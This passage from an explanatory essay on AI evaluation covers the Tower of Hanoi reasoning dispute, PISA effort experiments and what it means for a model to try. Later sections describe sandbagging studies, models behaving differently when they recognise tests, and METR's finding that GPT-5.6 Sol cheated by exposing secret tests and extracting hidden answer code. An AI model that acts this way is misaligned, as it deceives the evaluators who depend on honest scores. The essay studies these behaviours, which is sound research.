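Fodor points out that a model may learn the form of a benchmark's questions without seeing the questions themselves. Using fresh problems, even carefully written and marked ones, doesn't rule this out. People who practise parts of an intelligence test get higher scores, but those scores then predict their performance on other tasks less well. Similarly, a model that has practised on thousands of GitHub issues may be able to fix new ones and still be much worse at deciding what a program should do.

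## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: what a failed test refutes

A model can pass SWE-bench because it remembers the answers or because the tests are lenient. Neither would explain a failure, but failures can be disputed too. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a failure by reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Other researchers have disagreed ever since over what this shows about the models' ability to reason.

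### Larger and larger puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues worried in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that models might have seen the questions from established mathematics benchmarks in training, so they used four puzzles that a computer can make larger without changing the rules.

The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, largest at the bottom, starts on the first of three pegs. The solver has to move it to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, we move the top seven to the middle peg, move the largest to the third, and then move the seven on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

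In Checker Jumping, the solver slides and jumps checkers to swap a red row with a blue row. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning, and also OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move.

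On the smallest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning versions. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, but at larger sizes every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all five-disk towers, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers and practically none with nine. Near the sizes where they began to fail, the models also wrote less reasoning than they had for easier puzzles, although they had room for more.

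Shojaee and colleagues then added a solution procedure to the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping. The models failed at roughly the same puzzle sizes as before. Carrying out a procedure should be easier than inventing one, so the researchers took this as further evidence that the models are bad at following logical steps. They concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". However, the Checker Jumping procedure was to try every legal move and go back after a dead end, so the models still had to search for the solution.

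### What the prediction assumed

The argument depends on the prediction that a model that can reason will print a correct list of moves. As Duhem pointed out about physics, a prediction like this needs further assumptions. The main ones here are:

- The puzzle has a solution.
- The whole list fits into the longest answer the model can give.
- The model tries to print the whole list and doesn't break off.
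- It can keep track of the pieces while it writes.
- It makes almost no slips over hundreds of moves.
- A list of moves is the right way to show the ability.

A wrong list may mean that the model can't reason, or only that one of these assumptions is false.

### Impossible crossings and unfinished lists

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and rejected several of the assumptions. The clearest case was River Crossing, where the simulator had marked models down for not solving puzzles with six or more pairs, which are impossible with a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these puzzles, but pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

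Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers ran into output limits. He estimates that each move takes about ten tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). If a model can write 64,000 tokens, the list of moves for 12 disks fits, at 40,950, but the list for 13 doesn't, at 81,910. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen attributes this to models ending their answers before they reach the limit, and he cites one answer that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

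This explains answers that are correct but incomplete. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models usually made an illegal move long before the end, at around move 40 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B got the first 22 of 127 moves right, then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It kept making invalid moves and stopped at "move 63", claiming that all the disks were on the last peg.

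Lawsen's third objection was that listing moves is a poor way for a model to show that it understands the puzzle. He asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, but admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could write one from memory. They compare a model that answers with a program to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. Their objection is reasonable, but a model could also have memorised move lists for small towers, which would make its successes at five disks less impressive too.

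### Changing one assumption at a time

If long answers were the problem, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, starting each request from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed from about eight disks on. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

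The same researchers repeated River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. With a boat for four, the model got as many as 100 pairs across. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same pattern for 197 crossings. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist. The impossible puzzles therefore explain some of the failures that Shojaee and colleagues reported, but not all.

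In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed the need to remember where the disks were. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported each new position. The models failed on smaller puzzles than when they had to write out the whole solution at once, and they often kept returning to the same positions. Each setting was run only once, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no support to the idea that losing track of the disks caused the failures.

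### Many small slips

A model might know exactly what to do and still make occasional mistakes. Suppose it gets each move right 99.5% of the time, and one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance of a perfect list is then 0.995 raised to the power of the number of moves. The table also shows the result for a model that gets 99.9% of moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect list at 99.5% per move | Perfect list at 99.9% per move |
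|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

The model uses the same method and has the same error rate per move in every row. Only the number of moves changes, yet its score falls from 86% with five disks to under 1% with ten. Cutting the error rate to a fifth delays this fall by only about two disks.

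A sudden fall is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) treat it as such evidence in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They gave nine kinds of puzzle, including Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing, to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. The models again did well on small puzzles, and their accuracy then dropped sharply as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. The researchers hypothesize that accuracy would decline gradually if a model were genuinely reasoning and collapse if it were matching patterns. But their own formula for the chance of success in the Tower of Hanoi, which is also the one behind the table, produces a collapse even if the model's method never changes. The models they tested are no longer among the strongest, so the results are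 weak evidence about today's best models.

A constant error rate can't explain everything either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, the first error should come at about the same place in any long list of moves.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that small errors build up inside the model as the text gets longer, because at each step it gives a little weight to irrelevant items as well as the few it should attend to. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, including a ten-disk tower for which the model had to give only the first *c* moves. They numbered the disks at random, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and supplied a rule for choosing the disk. The rule is to write the move number in binary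 and count the position of the last 1 from the right. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the solver moves the third-smallest disk.

The models' accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew. It followed a curve with two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and a number *q*, which counts the directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, their formula simplifies to

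accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. The curve fits the real data well, but with two adjustable numbers it could fit many smooth declines.

Shojaee and colleagues had run DeepSeek-R1 without any randomness in its choice of words, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random word choice as the cause, but not the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arise before the model chooses a word.

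Both groups observed that models fail even when they have the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out steps reliably as part of reasoning, so they attribute the failure to the models' reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli think that a model with the procedure has nothing left to reason about, so they attribute the failure to something else. More runs wouldn't resolve this, because the two groups disagree about what to call reasoning. Utsho and colleagues define it as producing a sequence of valid steps that reaches the goal. On that definition, every wrong list of moves is a failure of reasoning, whatever caused it.

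If slips are the problem, correcting them should restore success. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their program asked a model for one move at a time, showed it only what it needed for that move, and repeated the question until one answer led by a fixed number of votes. If a model is right 99% of the time on each move and all its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the error rate to about one in a hundred million per move, which gives a 99% chance of finishing the tower without an error. The real system did so using fairly small models without extended reasoning.

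### Competence and performance

Chomsky drew his distinction between competence and performance for language. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English, but few people understand it when they hear it. With pencil and paper, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. This is a good reason to think the difficulty comes from limited memory rather than from not knowing the grammar.

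The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect the same distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes his argument, adds that such comparisons are often uneven, since people in experiments may get instructions and practice trials while models get only the question. In the Tower of Hanoi, a person moving wooden disks can always see where they are. Few people could dictate 255 moves with their eyes shut, but we wouldn't say that those who fail can't reason.

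Researchers call obstacles of this kind auxiliary task demands, meaning difficulties a test adds to the one it is meant to measure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of counting the letter r in "strawberry", which language models have often got wrong. They receive text as tokens instead of letters, so the failure is weak evidence that they can't count. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports that such demands can hide the abilities of weaker models, as they do with young children. A hard answer format may therefore exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

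People can underestimate the abilities of animals and machines as well as overestimate them. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing to see humanlike abilities in animals, the opposite mistake to anthropomorphism. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) similarly criticizes tests of language models that ignore what a task requires besides the ability being tested.

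### An excuse that can fail

The distinction between competence and performance helps us judge test-takers fairly when a test is unfair, but it can also make a false claim impossible to refute. Someone could say that a program that moves disks at random understands the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but has trouble with execution. If we can blame any failure on performance, the claim that a model can reason no longer predicts anything, as happened with von Osten's claim that his horse could add.

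An excuse for a failed test is legitimate when it names a specific obstacle and predicts, before anyone runs the test, that removing the obstacle will restore success. Lawsen's point about output limits implied that Gemini 2.5 Pro would solve eight disks if it had to write only a few moves at a time. The model still failed under that condition, so output limits don't excuse its failure at eight disks. If models lose track of the disks, showing them the position should help, but it didn't in the one small experiment. If they make occasional slips, voting on each move should work, and it did.

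Raju and Netrapalli tested their own excuses in this way. Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it added long numbers. They guessed that the model was switching methods depending on the length of the numbers. When they made it follow one method digit by digit and avoided the word "addition", its accuracy fitted the formula's curve. They also reasoned that if irrelevant tokens distract the model, labelling each digit with its place should improve its multiplication. With the labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them. These results count for more than the good fit of the curve, because the predictions could easily have failed.

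A change to the test must not do the test-taker's work for it. In the million-move experiment, a program divided up the task, kept track of the position and counted the votes. This is good evidence that small models can nearly always choose the next move correctly, but not that any of them could organise the whole task alone. Lawsen asked the models for a program, which spared them from printing the moves but left open whether they were recalling the program from memory. A variant of the puzzle with unfamiliar rules would have tested that.

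A measure of competence other than the model's answers also helps. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes using the probabilities that a model gives to different pieces of text. A model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may fail a false-belief test because it can't give its answer in the required form, but still give the correct ending of the story a higher probability than the wrong one. Competence then becomes something we can measure and find missing, rather than whatever is left after we have excused the failures.

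People who claim that a model has an ability should also say in advance which failure would change their minds. In one set-up in *LEAD* (2026), the prompt explains the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the model sees only the current position. It has to give one move and the position that follows, so the researchers can tell whether it chose the wrong move or chose correctly and then misplaced a piece. The model doesn't have to write out a long list of moves, remember earlier ones or discover a strategy. If it still regularly chooses the wrong disk, few obstacles remain that could explain the failure.

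## Low scores from low effort: paid pupils and models trained to hold back

Even a short, clear question with an easy answer format tests an ability only if the test-taker tries to answer it. Pupils often have little reason to try. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, regularly tests 15-year-olds around the world in mathematics, reading and science through a programme called PISA. Governments take the PISA rankings very seriously, but the results don't affect a pupil's grades or chances of a university place.

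### Twenty-five dollars in an envelope

On the 2012 PISA mathematics test, Shanghai came first and the United States 36th out of 65. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) asked whether effort explained part of the difference. They gave pupils 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from earlier PISA tests. The trial included 447 pupils at two American schools and 656 at four Shanghai schools (Gneezy 2018, public trial registration).

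Just before the test, about half of the American pupils, chosen at random, received an envelope containing 25 one-dollar bills. The experimenters told them the money was theirs, but they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Pupils in Shanghai received about the same value in Chinese money, converted using the local price of a Big Mac. The other pupils took the test without a reward. Nobody knew about the test or the money in advance, so the money could change only how hard pupils worked during the 25-minute test, not how much they studied for it.

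Without the money, the American pupils averaged 10.2 right answers and the Shanghai pupils 20.5. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017), reports that the money raised American scores by 1.4 to 1.6 questions, depending on which differences between pupils the researchers adjusted for. In Shanghai the gain was about 0.2, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers repeated the experiment there in 2018 with more pupils and again found no improvement.

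The American pupils seem to have improved by working harder. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, yet many unpaid pupils left questions blank in the second half of the test. Paid pupils attempted about 10 percentage points more of those later questions. The share of attempted questions they got right was also about 4 points higher, whereas extra guessing would have lowered it. The money most helped pupils whose earlier results suggested a score near the national average. Pupils far below the average also attempted more questions but hardly gained, probably because they didn't understand the material.

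The researchers think pupils in Shanghai were already doing their best. The money may also have failed to motivate them. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024) report that money's advantage over psychological incentives is larger in WEIRD cultures (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) than elsewhere. The Shanghai pupils may also have had little room to improve, with 20.5 right answers out of 25, although the best of the three schools gained the most in the first round. The unpaid pupils kept answering to the end of the test, which supports the researchers' explanation.

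### What effort does to a ranking

The 2017 working paper estimated that the same extra effort on the real test would raise the American average by 22 to 24 points, enough to move the country from 36th to 19th in 2012. This assumes that the effect in two schools would carry over to the whole country and that no other country's pupils would try harder. The working paper called it "problematic" to rank countries by tests like PISA. The 2019 version was more cautious, saying that the results "raise the possibility" that rankings reflect motivation as well as ability.

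Effort explains only a small part of the 10.3-question gap between the two groups in the experiment, since the money closed about a seventh of it. Sally Sadoff, one of the researchers, told the education news outlet The Hechinger Report that they were "by no means fully closing the gap".

In *Taking PISA Seriously*, Akyol, Krishna and Wang (2018) studied effort without paying anyone, by looking at how long pupils spent on each question in the 2015 science test and which questions they skipped. Sawchuk (2018), in *If Students Aren't Trying on International Tests*, reports that the researchers classed 14% of pupils in Korea as not serious, 23% in the United States and 67% in Brazil. They estimated that if these pupils had tried, Portugal might have risen from 31st place to 19th or 16th, but the United States only by two to five places from 27th.

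An OECD analyst, Miyako Ikeda, replied that effort affects countries' scores but not their relative positions. She argued that the changes would be much smaller if pupils everywhere tried harder, and that many would fall within the test's margin of error. Her point about the margin of error is a good one, but rankings would stay the same only if low effort lowered every country's score by about the same amount, which seems unlikely if the share of unserious pupils varies from 14% to 67%. Those percentages are doubtful, however, because a pupil may skip a question because they don't care or because they can't do it, and weaker pupils skipped more often. The OECD has since published measures of pupils' engagement, but says they are not meant for adjusting scores.

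### One score and two unknowns

The difficulty with PISA is an example of what statisticians call an identification problem. Let *a* be the share of questions that a pupil could answer with full effort, and *e* the share on which they make that effort. If we ignore guessing,

score = *a* × *e*.

As with the invented agents that scored 80 out of 100, one score can't determine both *a* and *e*, however precisely we measure it.

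Paying the pupil gives us a second score, but it also adds a third unknown, because we don't know how hard they try when paid. Suppose that the score rises from 40% to 48%. All the pupils in this table fit both results:

| Ability | Effort without pay | Effort with pay | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 83% | 100% | 40%, then 48% |
| 60% | 67% | 80% | 40%, then 48% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 40%, then 48% |

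The two scores show that effort rose by a fifth and that the pupil can answer at least 48% of the questions, but not how much more the pupil could do.

Gneezy and colleagues compared groups and tested each pupil once, so their results can't show which pupils held back. They can show that the unpaid American group could have scored higher on average. The next question is what counts as trying for a program that money doesn't motivate.

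### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from an old philosophical idea that a person who would do something if they tried is able to do it. They propose that a model has a capability if trying would reliably lead to success. They require reliability because a single success may be luck, and they also want the analysis to distinguish competence from performance.

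In their sense, a model tries to do a task when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output, so they don't assume that the model has a will. Asked "What is 23 + 34?", a model that answers 57 is probably trying to add. A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" gives the same answer, but the instruction explains it better than an attempt to add.

Harding and Sharadin tell such cases apart by varying the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that follows the instruction fails the first check because it still answers 57. A model that outputs a random number between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second. Neither check requires a correct answer, so a model that tries to add but gets the sum wrong can still pass both.

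An evaluator who follows their method asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, such as different prompt wordings and different settings for how the software picks each word. The evaluator discards every answer that wasn't an attempt, using a test of whether the model was trying that they chose in advance. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

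Suppose a model refuses 40 out of 100 questions and gets 54 of the other 60 right. Its ordinary score is 54%, but it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. If it attempted only the easy questions and could solve just a fifth of those it refused, its true rate would be 62%. Harding and Sharadin recognise that the success rate on attempted questions can overstate ability, and they advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

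Their analysis also applies to safety training. Developers often use human feedback to train a model to refuse, for example, to write hate speech. Afterwards the model rarely tries to write it, but certain prompts can still elicit it, and a little further training can undo the refusals. Harding and Sharadin conclude that safety training mostly reduces how often a model tries and leaves the ability in place.

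### Problems with "if it tried"

One objection, much older than language models, is that something can prevent an ability from showing. Most of us can break a vase, but not one wrapped in thick padding. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from the ability to use it in particular circumstances. A model behind a filter that blocks all hate speech could still write hate speech, though the model and filter together could not.

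Another objection, which the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised in the 1960s, concerns someone who would succeed if they tried but cannot try. Suppose that after safety training, no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech. We would probably say the training had removed the ability, even if the model would still succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment, which requires that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. They measure availability by how likely the model is to produce a suitable output. This answers the objection, but a tester who sees only refusals still has to work out whether that probability is zero or just very small.

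Discarding blank answers removes only part of the effect of low effort, because pupils can also answer half-heartedly. The paid American pupils got more of their attempted questions right than the unpaid ones, so some of the unpaid pupils' attempts must have been half-hearted. A half-hearted answer to a sum can still depend on the numbers and not on the wording, so it would pass both of Harding and Sharadin's checks.

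Deliberately wrong answers are harder still. Suppose a model always gives the correct sum plus one. Its answer to 23 + 34 is 58, which becomes 59 if we change 23 to 24 and stays 58 if we reword the question. By the two checks, the model is trying to add and always failing. Harding and Sharadin say that the checks are only one way to apply their definition, and the definition handles this case better. "It is giving the sum plus one" predicts every answer, so it is a better explanation than "it is trying to add". Under the definition, the evaluator should therefore discard the answers, even though they are strong evidence that the model can add.

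Somebody who guesses on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and the chance of getting two or fewer is less than one in a billion. A score of two therefore suggests that the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this reasoning to detect people who pretend to have lost their memory, but they can't use it to detect somebody who knows the answers and deliberately scores 25.

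Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone will never fully determine the best explanation of an answer, and that evaluators may sometimes have to look inside the model. They also accept that their two checks can't distinguish abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions.

### Models that hold back

AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models of the time could follow an instruction to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general tests. They also trained models to hide particular abilities. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research found that some models did worse at arithmetic when documents in the test suggested that a high score would lead to the removal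 of some of their abilities.

These experiments show that models can hold back, but not how often they do so when nobody has set up the situation. Sandbagging is still a more serious rival explanation than the one about the invented horse that could add but preferred not to, because we have examples of models sandbagging and know of conditions that produce it.

A model that holds back only in tests has to recognise them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked how likely each was to be a test. For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

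A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding information from users, when they showed awareness of being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, the behaviour changed with it, so awareness was at least part of the cause. The finding is about behaviour rather than ability, but it weakens any inference from tests to ordinary use. Even if an examiner draws questions at random from a large pool, the answers are not a random sample of what the model does elsewhere if it can tell that it is in a test.

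The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied whether evaluators could catch sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform in certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models by studying the models' answers, examining their internal workings or training them further, but couldn't reliably tell them apart from the others.

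Further training did consistently bring out the full performance of the models that were holding back, even when the trainers used a single correct demonstration of the task. But it sometimes improved the honest models as well, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training can teach a new ability as well as bring out an existing one. Gneezy and colleagues avoided this problem because their pupils had no time to learn any mathematics between seeing the money and starting the test. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if only a little extra training is enough, this is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. One demonstration is very little training, so an evaluator may learn from it what a model can do without finding out whether the model was holding back.

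### Why success usually counts for more

A test-taker may fail because of low effort, a confusing prompt or a lack of the ability being tested. On Harding and Sharadin's account, reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to establish that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks one would require ruling out every set of conditions. Evaluators can try only some of these, so success seems to be better evidence of an ability than failure is of its absence, although success can also mislead.

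Luck is the easiest explanation to rule out. With four options per question, somebody who knows the answer is four times as likely to get it right as somebody who guesses. After twenty right answers in a row, the likelihood ratio in favour of knowledge is 4²⁰, or more than a trillion to one. Picking the best score from several people or models makes a lucky result more likely, but a few more questions will usually rule out luck.

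Memorisation is harder to rule out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent without the ability has memorised all the answers to a published test. A perfect score then gives a likelihood ratio of at most 10 to 1 in favour of the ability, even if the test has a thousand questions. Likewise, if there is a 10% chance that an able agent would hold back throughout, a complete failure favours the absence of the ability by at most 10 to 1, however long the test is.

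In this calculation, a success that may come from memory is no better as evidence than a failure that may come from low effort. But the examiner can rule out memory by writing new questions that the agent cannot have seen, which doesn't require the agent's cooperation. To rule out low effort, the examiner has to change how hard the agent tries, and may not know whether a reward or further training has succeeded. Successes are therefore much better evidence than failures when the questions are new and hard to guess, but may be no better when the answers are public.

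New questions would not have exposed the invented agent that always picked the longest option. Harding and Sharadin describe a similar real case. BERT, an older language model, scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from others, mostly by using three simple shortcuts, such as answering yes when the statements had enough words in common. It did badly only when researchers wrote questions on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

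How much this matters depends on what the ability is for. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who seems able to spot forged Ming vases but has only memorised which vases are genuine. An auctioneer who sells only those vases could reasonably employ him, but a museum buying newly discovered ones could not. With dangerous abilities, a memorised answer can be enough, because working instructions for a weapon are equally harmful whether the model worked them out or remembered them.

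## GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: one set of runs, three estimates

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, could complete. The model tried to raise its score by forbidden means, so the score could overstate its ability, whereas pupils who don't care about a test may score below theirs. From the same runs, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

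### Measuring a model in human hours

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

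The current set has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of two and eight hours give four hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate, usually an expert's. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

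log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β(log *h* − log *t*).

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of *t*, the curve is a falling S. An equivalent form is easier to calculate with:

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^β.

When *t* equals *h* the odds are 1, so the model succeeds half the time.

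Suppose an invented model makes 100 attempts at one-hour tasks and passes 80, then makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks and passes 20. Its odds of success are 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones. Making the task 16 times longer divides the odds by 16, so β is 1. At one hour the odds are *h*^β, so *h*^β = 4 and *h* is four hours. This estimate comes from the fitted curve, since the model never attempted a four-hour task.

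### What the model did

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, though it believes the prompt and task wording also affect how often models cheat.

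METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs in which the model cheated, and several people then review the flagged runs. A cheating run that goes undetected counts as an ordinary success.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
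| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR wrote that it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of what Sol can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks.

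The invented model shows how one set of runs can produce such different results. Suppose that, with nothing else changed, its 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks were 20 honest passes, 40 honest failures and 40 cheats.

| Treatment of the 40 cheats | Success at 1 hour | Success at 16 hours | β | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 80% | 20% | 1 | 4 hours |
| Discard | 80% | 33% | 0.75 | 6.3 hours |
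| Count as success | 80% | 60% | 0.35 | about 50 hours |

The last estimate is three times as long as the longest task the model attempted. Success falls only from 80% to 60% over the lengths tested, so the curve has to be extrapolated well past the longest task to reach 50%. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is one hour under every rule, because the model didn't cheat on the short tasks.

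### What each rule takes for granted

Let *c* be the share of the 40 cheating runs that the invented model would have passed without cheating. Its honest success rate on the 16-hour tasks is then (20 + 40*c*)/100.

Counting cheats as failures sets *c* to zero, which assumes that a model that cheated could not have done the task honestly. This is sometimes true, since a model may look for a loophole because it is stuck, but a model may also cheat on a task it could have done. One can defend the rule without this assumption on the grounds that a faked result is useless to an employer. The estimate then describes how often the model delivers honest work, and its ability may be greater.

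Discarding the cheating runs sets *c* to one third, the model's success rate when it did not cheat. This treats the cheating as random and therefore uninformative. Harding and Sharadin's method suggests this rule, because a model that extracts the answer isn't trying to do the task. But their warning about success rates on attempted questions applies here, because the remaining runs overstate the model's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

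Counting cheating runs as successes gives the same number as assuming that the model could have passed all of them honestly, which few people would believe. A more natural reason for the rule is that the ability being measured is reaching the goal by any route. This makes sense if the concern is that a model will break through security measures, since finding a hidden answer takes skill. But it fits badly with a scale of human hours, because METR timed people who did the tasks as instructed. Someone allowed to steal the answer to a 16-hour task might need only one hour.

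METR based its conclusions about Sol mostly on other evidence, citing benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research. This seems reasonable, but the trend predicts how capable a typical new model will be and would be slow to reveal an exceptional one. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

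### Where the curve has little to hold on to

Cheating was an unusually large source of doubt, but time horizons were already sensitive to smaller choices of method. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point to longer tasks, as it did for the invented model. METR called the penalty a mistake, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

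The same March 2026 analysis reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR counted those failures as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had raised the estimate by making the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 by 40%, although Anthropic said that it had not trained on them.

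Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how well several curves predict held-back results for 26 models. Like METR's, their statistical model treats ability as a latent variable, which one can use without believing that it exists. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, and their version predicted better. It was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range were all about equally hard for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

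They warn that the line could bend again for tasks longer than any in the set. None of METR's tasks takes more than 30 hours, so the estimates of 71 and 270 hours for Sol both extrapolate beyond the tested range. METR had warned on its tracker since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### What more tasks would settle

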